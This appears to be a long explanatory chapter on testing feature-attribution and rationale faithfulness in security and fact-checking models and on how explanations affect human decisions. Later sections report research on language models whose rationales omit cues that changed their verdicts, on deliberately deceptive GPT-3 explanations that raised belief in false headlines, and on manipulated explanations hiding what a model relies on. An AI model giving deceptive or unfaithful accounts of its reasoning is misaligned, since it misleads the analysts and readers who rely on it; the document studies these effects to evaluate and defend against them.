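When two explanations contradict each other, an analyst should test the disputed point by rerunning the model. To find out whether numpy raised or lowered this file's score, she can remove the word and run the model again. The score rises to 0.90, so numpy had lowered it. Averaging the two explanations would give numpy a value of 0.025, which isn't useful. If her tool can't rerun the model, she should ignore the disputed word, inspect the code or log herself, and report the contradiction to whoever maintains the model.

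### The deletion test

Developers can test an explanation method in a similar way, on many cases at once. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, remove the k features that an explanation ranks highest and measure the score that remains:

$$DA_k(x)=f(x\mid x_1=0,\ldots,x_k=0)$$

Here f is the model's score for its original verdict on the case x, and x₁ to x_k are the removed features. If the explanation is faithful, the score should fall quickly.

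The suspicious login from earlier scored 0.90 because of repeated failures, an unknown user and a rare address. SHAP ranks them in that order. Suppose a language model's rationale puts the rare address first, then the unknown user, then the failures. A developer can remove the features in each order and compare the results with the average over all possible orders, which is what random removal would give:

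| Order of removal | Start | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Average height of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Rationale | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Random | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Lower values are better, so SHAP does better than random removal and the rationale does worse. Without the random row, the rationale's drop would look impressive, but the score falls to 0.05 whatever the order of removal.

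The test can miss a feature's effect when another column carries the same information. If a missing mailbox also indicates that the user is unknown, removing only one of the two columns may leave the score unchanged. Developers should remove such columns together.

More seriously, deletion can create impossible inputs, as SHAP does when features are correlated. For example, if a developer replaces a connection's largest packet size with the average for all traffic, the new value may be smaller than the connection's smallest packet size.

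In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) studied how much such impossible records matter. They adapted four explanation methods to respect rules about network data, for example by repairing the altered records that LIME uses. They then measured faithfulness as the correlation between a feature's importance and the effect of replacing that feature with its mean. The correlation for LIME changed sign in 5 of 12 comparisons, including all four with a neural network.

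The adapted LIME's average correlation on the neural network fell from 0.28 to −0.07, but this doesn't show that it is less faithful. The researchers haven't measured how often the replacements in the faithfulness test break the rules. If they often do, the test may give higher scores to explanations that also draw on impossible records. The researchers also acknowledge that following the rules doesn't guarantee realistic traffic.

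### Randomising, repeating and changing the input slightly

A deletion test is more convincing alongside three cheaper ones.

The first test is to replace the network's learned parameters with random numbers and explain the same case again. If the shares for the login are still close to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15, they can't reflect anything the network learned. Bhusal and colleagues report that some explanation methods fail this test. For a decision tree, a developer can instead shuffle the labels in the training data and retrain. The test catches only severe failures, because an explanation can change completely and be wrong both times.

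Developers should also run the explanation method twice on the same input and count how many of the top features appear in both lists. When Warnecke and colleagues did this on four security models, the average overlap for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA was below 50% on every model. On the one that reads raw Android app code, 4% or less of the top 50 features reappeared. Methods that use the network's internal calculations directly gave identical results each time.

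But an explanation can be repeatable without being right. In six of El-Mahmoud and colleagues' comparisons, standard LIME produced the same top features in every run. With the adapted version, the overlap in top features across runs fell to 39–86%. The adapted version changed both how LIME draws its altered records and how it repairs them, so the comparisons don't show which change reduced the overlap.

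Finally, a developer can change the input slightly, say from ten failed logins to eleven, and compare the explanations. The explanation shouldn't change much if the score barely moves, but a faithful explanation has to change if the model treats eleven failures very differently from ten.

A program that named the rare address as the main reason for every alert would get perfect scores on the last two tests. It would fail the test in which the developer randomises the model, so it's worth running all of them.

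### Which methods did best on security models

Warnecke and colleagues compared six methods on neural networks that detect Android malware, malicious PDFs and vulnerable source code. Integrated gradients did best in the deletion test on average, closely followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a score back through the network's layers. The researchers recommended both. Later studies have produced different rankings:

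| Method | Warnecke and colleagues (lower is better) | Kalakoti and colleagues (higher is better) | El-Mahmoud and colleagues (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.43, first of six | 0.18, last of four | 0.57, second of four |
| SHAP | 0.82, last | 0.40, third | 0.63, first |
| LIME | 0.58, third | 0.42, second | 0.28, last |
| DeepLIFT | – | 0.76, first | 0.51, third |

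*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the middle column. It explains a network that sorts alerts from a university SOC in Estonia into important and irrelevant ones. The last column shows the standard versions of the methods on a neural network. DeepLIFT compares the activity inside a network with its activity on a reference input.

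The studies used different models, data and measures, so the table can't show which method is best in general. Even within the Estonian study, integrated gradients came last on one measure of faithfulness and second on another. A SOC should therefore test the methods on its own detector.

Kalakoti and colleagues also scored "reliability", which measured how well explanations matched five features that SOC analysts considered important. DeepLIFT came first here too, and the researchers take the match as validation, although the score measures plausibility. A faithful explanation would score low if the network relied on something irrelevant.

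Some methods also fail on harmless cases. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA need some altered copies of the input to get the opposite verdict, but removing random features from a harmless app rarely causes it to be classified as malicious. For one Android detector, only 31% of harmless apps had at least 5% of their copies classified as malicious. For one of the remaining apps, SHAP gave every feature a share of zero. This is a serious problem in a SOC, where analysts spend much of their time deciding whether an alert is safe to close.

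### Where exact Shapley values mislead

Better sampling can't solve every problem, because even exact Shapley values can be misleading. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features, A and B, and these outputs:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain has A = 1 and B = 1. When A is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of B. But A gets a Shapley value of 0 and B gets 0.25.

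Here SHAP starts from the average of all four outputs, 0.75. Fixing A first raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. Fixing B first raises it from 0.75 to 1.25, and fixing A then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. A's gain and loss average to 0. Fixing B adds 0.50 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so B's average is 0.25.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of variables, but it doesn't show how common such models are. The login example avoids this problem because each abnormal feature can only raise the score. In such a model, there are no losses to cancel out gains, so a share of zero means that the feature made no difference in any combination.

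Some critics would keep Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) proposes changing the quantity that the features share. For example, a group of features could be assigned 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. A would then get 1 and B would get 0. This is better for finding what guarantees a verdict, but it no longer shows how far each feature moved the score from the average.

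*Extending XReason* (2025) used intrusion-detection data to compare SHAP and LIME with minimal sets of features that guarantee the model's verdict. The average rank correlations were only 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. They were low partly because the comparison gives every feature in the set the same rank and every other feature the next rank. SHAP and LIME rank features individually, so they could hardly match it perfectly.

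Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and integrated gradients can in the worst case do no better than random guessing at predicting how changing a feature would affect the output. Suppose a model uses only the number of failed logins and gives a score of 0.05 for none, 0.90 for ten and 0.88 for eleven. With no failures as the baseline, the ten failures are credited with +0.85 of the score, but one more failure would lower it.

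The theorem covers the worst case, and many models will not be that bad. But the researchers also found failures on eight standard datasets. They suggest running the model many times with the change in question, which is the same remedy as for the disputed word in the Python file.

### Exposing artefacts in the training data

Explanations can be useful for finding artefacts, which are patterns in the training data that have nothing to do with the task. Warnecke and colleagues found artefacts in all four of their security models.

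The PDF detector relied partly on the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document, which has no obvious connection to malware. It also relied heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the harmless ones. JavaScript is a sensible warning sign, but an attacker who avoided or disguised it might get past the detector.

One Android detector treated an app as harmless partly because it used a touchscreen, appeared in the app launcher and had permission to use the internet. Malicious apps often have all three. The detector of vulnerable code gave weight to semicolons, brackets and equals signs, and it cut every piece of code to 50 tokens (words or symbols), which sometimes removed essential parts. All these models were right on 91% to 99% of test cases. Accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the test data came from the same collections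 as the training data and had the same artefacts.

The explanations also showed where the models had learned something relevant. In classifying malicious apps, the first Android detector gave weight to the permission to send text messages, which some malware uses to run up charges on premium numbers.

Developers can test the suspicion directly, so they don't need a perfectly faithful explanation for this purpose. For the letter-sized boxes, they would count how often they occur in malicious and harmless files, then vary the number of boxes in a sample of files to see whether the detector's scores change. If the scores change, the developers should retrain the detector without the feature and test it on files from another source.

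### Generated rationales and stated reasoning

Suh and colleagues considered adding a language model to answer users' questions about the code classifier. They warn that the language model might invent an answer if a user asked it to describe the classifier's reasoning, which nobody knows.

A language model can also misdescribe its own output. In Sun and colleagues' 2025 experiment, models tended to mention the wrong words when they explained their uncertainty. Newer models may do better, but a newsroom or SOC should still test its own system before relying on its explanations.

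One test is to add a cue that shouldn't decide the verdict. Suppose a SOC runs a language model on 500 alerts, then runs it again with the note "the last shift thought this was harmless". The verdict changes on 60 alerts, but only 15 of the 60 rationales mention the note. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the SOC also repeats the original run without the note, and 10 verdicts change. The note therefore probably changed about 50 verdicts, and at least 35 of the rationales for those verdicts don't mention it.

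Some models write out their reasoning before the verdict, so the reasoning can influence the verdict, unlike a rationale written afterwards. It may still leave out the note. A developer can check how much the reasoning matters by changing one step, such as the conclusion that an address is harmless, and having the model continue from there. If the verdict never changes, the model probably didn't need that step. If it does change, the step mattered, but so may something the model didn't write down.

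### Manipulated explanations

People can also manipulate explanations. Warnecke and colleagues and Bhusal and colleagues describe research in which a manipulated explanation hid what a model relied on or looked normal even though the verdict was wrong. Most of these attacks need some access to the system, and many would be hard to adapt to program code, where a small change can break the program. Warnecke and colleagues therefore found the practical risk difficult to judge.

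The faithfulness tests offer limited protection because an explanation method can pass on ordinary cases and fail on one designed to fool it. A SOC that buys a detector should at least run the tests on its own records, not just the seller's examples. For important cases, an analyst should also check the verdict against evidence that neither the detector nor its explanation produced, such as the original logs.

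## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

People can make worse decisions with a faithful explanation than with none, so developers also have to test explanations on people. Suppose an analyst and an AI system judge the same 100 alerts as malicious or harmless. Both are right on 60 and wrong on 10. Only the AI is right on another 20, and only the analyst is right on the last 10. Working alone, the analyst would get 70 right and the AI would get 80.

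Now the analyst sees the AI's verdict before she decides. Without explanations, she follows the AI on 14 of the 20 alerts where only it is right, and resists it on 8 of the 10 where only she is right. With explanations, she follows it on 18 of those 20 and resists it on 3 of those 10.

| | Alerts | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
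| Only the AI right | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Only the analyst right | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 81 |

With explanations, the analyst rejects correct advice from the AI four fewer times but gives up a correct judgement of her own five more times. Both changes raise her agreement with the AI, from 86 alerts to 95, so a manager who tracked only agreement would think the explanations were working.

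A trial with few AI errors can make almost any persuasive explanation look useful, because the result depends on the mix of alerts. The explanations raise her success rate by 20 percentage points on alerts that only the AI gets right and lower it by 50 on those that only she gets right. They therefore help overall only if the first kind is more than 2.5 times as common as the second. With 25 alerts of the first kind and 5 of the second, instead of 20 and 10, the same explanations would raise her score from 81.5 to 84.

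### What a sound trial needs

A sound trial randomly assigns people to work alone, with the AI's advice, or with the advice and an explanation. Comparing the first two groups shows whether the AI helps, and comparing the last two shows what the explanation adds. Scoring the AI alone on the same cases shows whether the person adds anything. Some trials lack a necessary comparison group. In Rajhans's triage experiment, for example, everyone received some form of explanation.

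In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public to share true news stories, report false ones or skip them. One group had no AI. Another could see a prediction and a confidence score from a detector that was right about 74% of the time. Three more groups could also see explanations, such as a heat map of important words or a chart of how much each related article counted. The explanations didn't improve performance, but they did help people adjust their trust to the detector's limitations. The detector predates modern language models, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

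The participants should be people who would use the tool, with about as much time as they have at work. The trial also needs enough cases where the AI is wrong. If people resist wrong advice 50% of the time without an explanation and 30% with one, researchers need about 90 judgements on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They need more if each person's judgements tend to go the same way.

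If the AI is wrong on 5% of cases, each group must make 1,800 judgements to yield about 90 on wrong advice. Researchers therefore usually include more errors than the tool would make in practice. They should report results separately for right and wrong advice, so that a SOC or newsroom can weight them by its own tool's error rate. The weighted result is only approximate, because people who see many errors become warier of the AI's advice.

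Two percentages describe reliance well. One is how often people switch to the AI's answer when only the AI is right (70% without explanations in the example, 90% with them). The other is how often they keep their own answer when only they are right (80% without explanations, 30% with them). To calculate these, researchers have to ask for people's answers before showing the advice. Answering first may make people rely on the advice less, so if a tool shows its verdict immediately, its trial also needs a group that sees the verdict without answering first.

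### Crowdworkers and journalists

Explanations that help lay people may not help professionals. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) tested both groups, with 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. Each person judged the truthfulness of eight news items, saw a simulated AI's rating, and judged them again. The AI was wrong on two of the eight.

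One group saw only the rating and basic details such as the source. A second group also saw highlighted claims, highlighted emotional language and a readability grade. A third saw the rating, the basic details and a free-text explanation.

| | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |
| AI | 75% | – |

The crowdworkers' improvement was significant and the journalists' wasn't. The journalists made 216 judgements in all, so one percentage point is about two judgements.

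The researchers conclude that free text brought crowdworkers close to the journalists' level. Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers when both had highlights (p = 0.02), but not when both had free text (p = 0.32). But the difference wasn't significant with the bare rating either (p = 0.06). The researchers also published no test comparing crowdworkers' accuracy with and without free text, which would be the direct way to show that it helped.

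The sample of journalists is too small to show that explanations don't help them. Between 7 and 10 journalists used each version of the system (the paper's text and table give different numbers), so there were only 14 to 20 judgements on wrong advice per version. If half of 18 such judgements were correct, the margin of error would be about 23 percentage points. The journalists also had little room to improve on 88%, and they came from media outlets that work with the research institute. A larger trial with harder items might find a benefit.

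People wrote the explanations, so the experiment can't show how well a model's own explanations would work. Schmitt and colleagues describe the free text as an idealised version of what a future system might produce. It could include facts from outside the article, for example from summaries on fact-checking sites. Crowdworkers may have benefited from these facts without learning anything about the AI. A group that saw the same facts without an AI rating would have helped show whether this happened.

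### Measuring blind trust

To measure how far people moved towards the AI's rating, Schmitt and colleagues used a score that is normally

$$\min\left(1,\max\left(0,\frac{R_1-R_0}{R_{AI}-R_0}\right)\right)$$

where R₀ is the person's first rating, R₁ is the second and R_AI is the AI's. If someone first rates an item 80% true, sees the AI's rating of 20% and changes to 50%, the score is 0.5. If the first rating already equals the AI's, the score is 1 if the person keeps it and 0 otherwise.

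The score can be misleading when a person's first rating is close to the AI's. If the AI's rating is 20%, a person who starts at 22% and stays there gets a 0, as if she had rejected its advice. If she had started at 20% and stayed there, she would have gotten a 1. A high score is also good only on items the AI got right, so interpreting the score requires knowing which items those were.

Both crowdworkers and journalists followed the AI significantly less on the two items it got wrong, so they didn't trust it completely. Both groups still became less accurate on those items after seeing its rating, though the journalists followed the wrong ratings less than the crowdworkers did. The researchers had chosen a clearly true story and a clearly false one for these errors to make them easier to notice. People might follow wrong ratings more often when the errors are subtle.

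The researchers warn that free text can lead to blind trust, especially among crowdworkers. This is plausible, since crowdworkers who had explanations reported more trust. But the published figures on how often people followed the AI are split by type of item, not by version of the system, so they show that wrong ratings misled people but not whether explanations made this worse.

The paper also suggests that media literacy protects people from blind trust. However, participants rated their own literacy, and there were only 27 journalists to divide into low, medium and high literacy groups. The paper says the journalists' literacy was significantly higher than the crowdworkers', but the average it reports for journalists (5.67 out of 7) is slightly lower than the one for crowdworkers (5.73).

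### A follow-up that probably isn't independent

*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with the same three versions and the same numbers of recruits (600) and exclusions (167) as the 2024 paper. Several test statistics are also identical, so the study appears to use the same participants and shouldn't count as a second experiment.

The 2025 paper is more cautious about the benefits. It says that explanations made the system seem clearer and more useful but didn't consistently improve performance, and that they could lead to overconfidence. Median accuracy was highest with free text, but results varied more from person to person.

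It also analyzes what participants wrote in their own words. Among those who saw no explanation, 20.3% asked how the AI reached its rating, compared with 10.0% of those who saw highlights and 8.3% of those who read free-text explanations. About 69% of answers on how people judge an article mentioned the source's reputation. The most common request was also for details about the source, which an explanation of the model would often not contain.

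People don't always use the explanations they ask for. Mohseni and colleagues cite research on a news recommender in which a large majority of readers said they wanted explanations, but readers in a follow-up test didn't open them.

### When explanations lower agreement

Explanations don't reliably increase trust. In *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection* (2025), Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology showed 344 online participants a discussion about new vaccine technologies. An AI had flagged two of the six comments as disinformation. One group saw only the flags. A second could click to read why the AI had flagged each comment, and a third also got a confidence score. The table gives median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

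| | Flag only | Explanation | Explanation and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Trust | 5.17 | 4.58 | 4.67 |
| Usability | 5.40 | 5.60 | 5.40 |
| Agreement with the AI | 6.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Understandability and usability didn't differ significantly. Trust seems to have fallen slightly with the plain explanation. The text describes this difference as significant, but the results table gives an adjusted p-value of 0.14, probably a misprint. The published test statistic of 2.71 gives a p-value of about 0.02 after the correction for three comparisons used elsewhere in the table. The effect on trust was not significant in a separate analysis that accounted for age, sex and other characteristics.

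The drop in agreement was clearer, and it remained in the separate analysis. Bezzaoui and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have confused people or led them to examine the flags more critically. Lower agreement means more underreliance where the flags were right and less overreliance where they were wrong. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether people's judgements got better or worse.

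Older participants reported lower trust, usability and understanding, whichever version they saw. A person 30 years older than another would rate trust about half a point lower on average. A newsroom that tested a tool only on young volunteers could overestimate how much its older staff will like it.

### Explanations that support a wrong answer

The clearest evidence of how explanations affect people who receive wrong advice comes from an experiment that gave it deliberately. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write an honest and a deceptive explanation for each of 28 news headlines. The deceptive ones argued that a true headline was false or that a false one was true.

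Each of the 589 participants who judged headlines saw 20. They rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's feedback, and could then change their rating. About half of the feedback was deceptive. 289 people received feedback with only a label, "true" or "false", while the other 300 also got an explanation.

A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points. Adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32 points, making the total increase about 45% larger than with the label alone.

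Explanations made wrong labels on true headlines more persuasive, but it is unclear how much the labels and explanations lowered belief. The paper reports that the label lowered it by 1.72 points and the explanation by a further 0.72, a total of 2.44 on a scale only four points long. However, the analysis includes interaction terms, which measure how much an effect differs between true and false headlines. If the two figures are interaction terms, the actual falls are 1.01 and 0.40, much closer in size to the effects on false headlines.

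Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This may partly reflect people's initial ratings. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can move only one point towards "definitely true" but three points towards "definitely false". The researchers didn't preregister this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between labels with and without explanations.

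People who did better on a test of reflective thinking weren't significantly less affected by deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe the headline after reading a deceptive explanation. The researchers didn't test what people actually knew, so overconfidence may explain this.

Another group judged trivia, and one of the printed examples shows why trials need a reliable answer key. An aircraft's black box is bright orange, but the key lists it as black and treats the explanation that it is orange as deceptive. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), bases its findings on the people who judged headlines.

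A fact-checking model that wrongly rates a claim true and generates reasons for the rating shows the reader much the same text as a deliberately deceptive system, so it can have the same effect. Most tools are wrong far less than half the time, so their average effect could still be positive. The researchers also selected the explanations, which an ordinary tool wouldn't do. On the other hand, the models that have since replaced GPT-3 write much more fluently.

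### When checking costs less than guessing

Defenders of explanations reply that these experiments mostly tested the wrong kind. They argue that an explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes checking the advice easier than guessing whether it is right. Danry and colleagues themselves cite research in which explanations reduced overreliance.

Suppose an AI is wrong on 20% of alerts, and each wrong verdict that an analyst accepts takes 30 minutes to fix. Accepting every verdict then adds an average of 6 minutes of rework per alert. If checking a verdict takes 10 minutes, she saves time by accepting it unchecked. But if an explanation points her to the decisive log entry and cuts checking to one minute, checking is faster overall, provided it would reveal the error.

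By the same argument, an explanation can also backfire. If a fluent rationale convinces the analyst that the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, she will expect to lose an average of 0.6 minutes by accepting its output, so she will skip even the one-minute check. If the AI's error rate really does fall to 2%, skipping the check makes sense when an error takes up 30 minutes, but not when it is a missed intrusion that takes up weeks. The analyst may skip it anyway, because the check takes time from her shift, while most of the harm from an intrusion falls on the organisation.

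The deceptive-explanation experiment provides some evidence for the reply. Some of its explanations didn't support their own conclusion even if everything in them was true. For example, news that an organisation is planning a bus tour doesn't show that it has announced a particular event. A reader can notice this without looking anything up, so checking takes almost no effort. Such explanations were 0.35 points less effective at making people believe false headlines. The difference for true headlines was similar, at 0.31 points, but not significant.

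Other results fit the reply less well. In Si and colleagues' 2023 experiment, giving people ten passages alongside a wrong explanation didn't significantly reduce overreliance, perhaps because reading ten passages takes effort. In the 2026 experiment by Warren and colleagues, the evidence was short and one click away, but people still used 36% of the wrong verdicts, although they might have used more without the evidence.

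A better test would give two groups of people the same verdicts and reasons, but link each reason to the exact log entry or passage for only one group. If the links help, that group should reject more wrong verdicts without rejecting more correct ones. Until someone runs such a trial with analysts or fact-checkers, linking reasons to their sources remains a sensible design principle with little direct evidence in this field.

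### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people think about a case before they can adopt the AI's answer. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on healthy food choices that compared three ways of limiting access to the AI's recommendations. The limits significantly reduced overreliance, but participants found them more demanding, which could discourage people from using the system.

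Having people decide before they see the AI's advice doesn't prevent overreliance. Participants in both the journalist and headline experiments gave their own rating first, and wrong advice still misled them. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice immediately, so rating first may have helped somewhat.

It also shows a SOC which alerts the analyst and the AI disagree on. In the example at the start of this section, they disagree on 30 of the 100 alerts, and the analyst without explanations resolves 22 of these correctly. If a second analyst rechecked all 30 and got at least 23 right, the total would rise above 82. It could reach at most 90, because nobody would recheck the ten alerts that the analyst and the AI both get wrong.

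However, the analyst has to triage every alert without help first, which uses up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. A SOC could require this unaided triage only for decisions with serious consequences, such as closing an alert on a critical server, and for a random sample of the rest.

### Showing evidence for and against

A tool can also present arguments against its own verdict alongside those for it. In Si and colleagues' experiment, this reduced overreliance but made users less accurate on claims that the model got right. On their figures, two-sided explanations lead to fewer user mistakes than one-sided ones only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time. If a user's mistake is five times as harmful when the model is wrong as when it is right, the threshold falls to about 12%.

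A newsroom might therefore show arguments for both sides only when publishing a wrong verdict would do serious harm, or when the tool often gets that kind of claim wrong. Each argument should come with a source. For the Eastmere turnout claim, the tool should report that it found no official figures supporting a fall by half, rather than make up an argument for balance.

Danry and colleagues also cite one of their earlier experiments, in which explanations framed as questions helped people spot faulty logic better than ordinary explanations did. A tool could display a question such as "Does a login from a new address show that someone stole the password?"

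They recommend teaching people logic as well. This could help readers reject an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion, but not one that reasons correctly from a false premise. For example, if a tool wrongly reports that turnout in Eastmere fell from 62% to 31%, the conclusion that turnout halved follows from those figures. The reader has to check the official results to find out that the second figure was 55%.

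## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to act

Once an analyst has checked a judgement, somebody else often has to decide what to do about it. A security chief decides whether to take a busy server offline, an editor whether to publish a verdict, and a minister whether to accuse a foreign group. These people rarely see the model's explanation, so they depend on what the analyst passes on.

### What the decision-maker receives

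For the energy company's intrusion, the analyst might write:

> Group X is likely to be responsible (about 70%). We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests mainly on program code that another group could have copied. A second team thinks Group Y is just as likely. Nobody has tested our code-matching software on programs built this year.

The note gives the judgement with its probability, the quality of the evidence, the dissent and the model's known limits. Without the note's last two sentences, the security chief would have no reason to ask the second team for its evidence or to doubt the code match.

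Official standards require most of this. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts at US intelligence agencies to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) similarly tell analysts to report differences that departments can't resolve. Neither document mentions AI, but both cover analysts' methods, so a model's known limits belong in the note too.

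The judgement also has to be specific enough to act on. Van Gerwen and colleagues describe software that predicted crime in Washington, DC, with high accuracy, but its "hot spots" covered the whole downtown pedestrian area, so police couldn't use them to plan. Officers planning searches for roadside bombs in Iraq found less accurate systems more useful because they accounted for the uncertainty in their predictions.

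### Words for probability

Readers understand words like "likely" differently, so both countries give each term a range:

| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
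| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The UK column comes from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale but a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale, so an analyst who shares an ally's report should include the ally's scale.

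The UK guidance recommends expressing probability in words because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% can look too precise. But van Gerwen and colleagues cite research in which people interpreted the words differently even when they had definitions. In another study they cite, numbers worked better than words alone for estimating probabilities, and adding words to the numbers made no significant difference. People who used numbers generally made less risky decisions and more accurate predictions, although less experienced analysts became overconfident.

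Analysts may also ignore the official scale. A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of US assessments says in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used it. That is one person's impression, but it is a reason to build the scale into the note template.

A tool that drafts the note should use the same fixed terms. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people sort alerts in a simulated SOC with an AI assistant. Participants accepted its recommendations more often when the wording was assertive, regardless of the alert's quality. This is weak evidence, because some participants weren't professional analysts and everyone saw the same alerts in the same order. But the effect is plausible, and standard terms take almost no effort to use.

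### Probability and confidence

Probability is how likely a statement is to be true, and analytic confidence is how sound and stable the basis for that probability is. The UK rates confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is.

A judgement can be uncertain and still deserve high confidence. Suppose a company's records show that 500 of its last 1,000 phishing emails came from one criminal group, and nothing distinguishes the newest email from the rest. An analyst can say with high confidence that there is about a 50% chance the group sent it. If she has only one anonymous tip about a group she has never studied, she might also say 50%, but the next piece of evidence could change her estimate a lot.

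Readers easily confuse confidence with probability, and may read "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" as "an attack is almost certain". ODNI therefore forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. According to a paper from the US National Intelligence University, the 2007 version of ODNI's directive required confidence levels without defining them, so agencies used them inconsistently. Readers learn more from the reason for low confidence, such as "another group could have copied the code", than from the word "low".

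### How senior officials read AI-supported intelligence

The best evidence on how senior officials treat this kind of material comes from the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed or ran focus groups with 30 people, mostly UK analysts and officials. They then presented 16 senior officials with a fictional election-security crisis that included invented outputs from a machine-learning classifier.

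The officials questioned the AI's findings much more than they usually question other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to establish why. They would use its output to start or direct an investigation, but not as the only basis for high-stakes action. They wanted other, readable sources to corroborate it.

A minority asked how the developers had trained and evaluated the model. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion and left others out of parts of it. One official admitted knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide. The researchers therefore recommend a report that anyone can read, with technical details available on request and short expert briefings before major decisions.

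The exercise had no group that received the same findings from a human source, so the researchers inferred the greater scrutiny by comparing the officials' behaviour with normal practice. The officials also knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful. They took part in January 2024, and the researchers expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became familiar, though familiarity alone would be a poor reason to do so.

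Hughes and colleagues recommend reducing a model's technical measures to accuracy and past consistency, then merging these into a single "statistical confidence" rating. This is convenient for a busy minister but could mislead. The detector in the earlier example, which checks 10,000 events a day, would get an excellent rating based on overall accuracy because it classifies 99% of events correctly, yet fewer than 9% of its alerts are real. The minister needs to know how often the model is right when it raises an alert.

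### The threshold for acting

Suppose p is the probability that the judgement is true. If the organisation acts and the judgement is false, it suffers a cost A. If it holds back and the judgement is true, it suffers a cost H. The expected loss is (1 − p)A from acting and pH from holding back, so acting is better when

$$(1-p)A<pH, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad p>\frac{A}{A+H}$$

Isolating a server that turns out to be clean might cost the energy company €40,000 in lost work, while leaving an intruder on it might cost €360,000. The threshold for isolating the server is therefore a 40/(40 + 360), or 10%, probability that an intruder is on it. Wrongly accusing Group X in public might cost €900,000 in lawsuits, lost credibility and harm to the people accused, while wrongly staying silent might cost €100,000. The threshold for a public accusation is therefore a 900/(900 + 100), or 90%, probability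 that Group X is responsible.

| Decision at a probability of 70% | Expected loss from acting | Expected loss from holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 0.7 × 360 = 252 | Act |
| Accuse Group X in public | 0.3 × 900 = 270 | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | Hold back |

A 70% probability is therefore more than enough to justify acting on the server, but far too low to justify the accusation. A clearer explanation can help only by changing that probability, for instance by showing that two reports rely on the same informant, or by pointing the analyst to new evidence.

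The organisation can only guess at the harms, but the decision depends only on their ratio. If the accusation is 70% likely to be true, making it is justified only if a false accusation does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as wrongly staying silent. People who disagree about the exact figures may still agree that a false accusation does much more harm than that. The organisation also has to count harm to others. If it ignores the harm to the accused, it will set the threshold for making an accusation too low.

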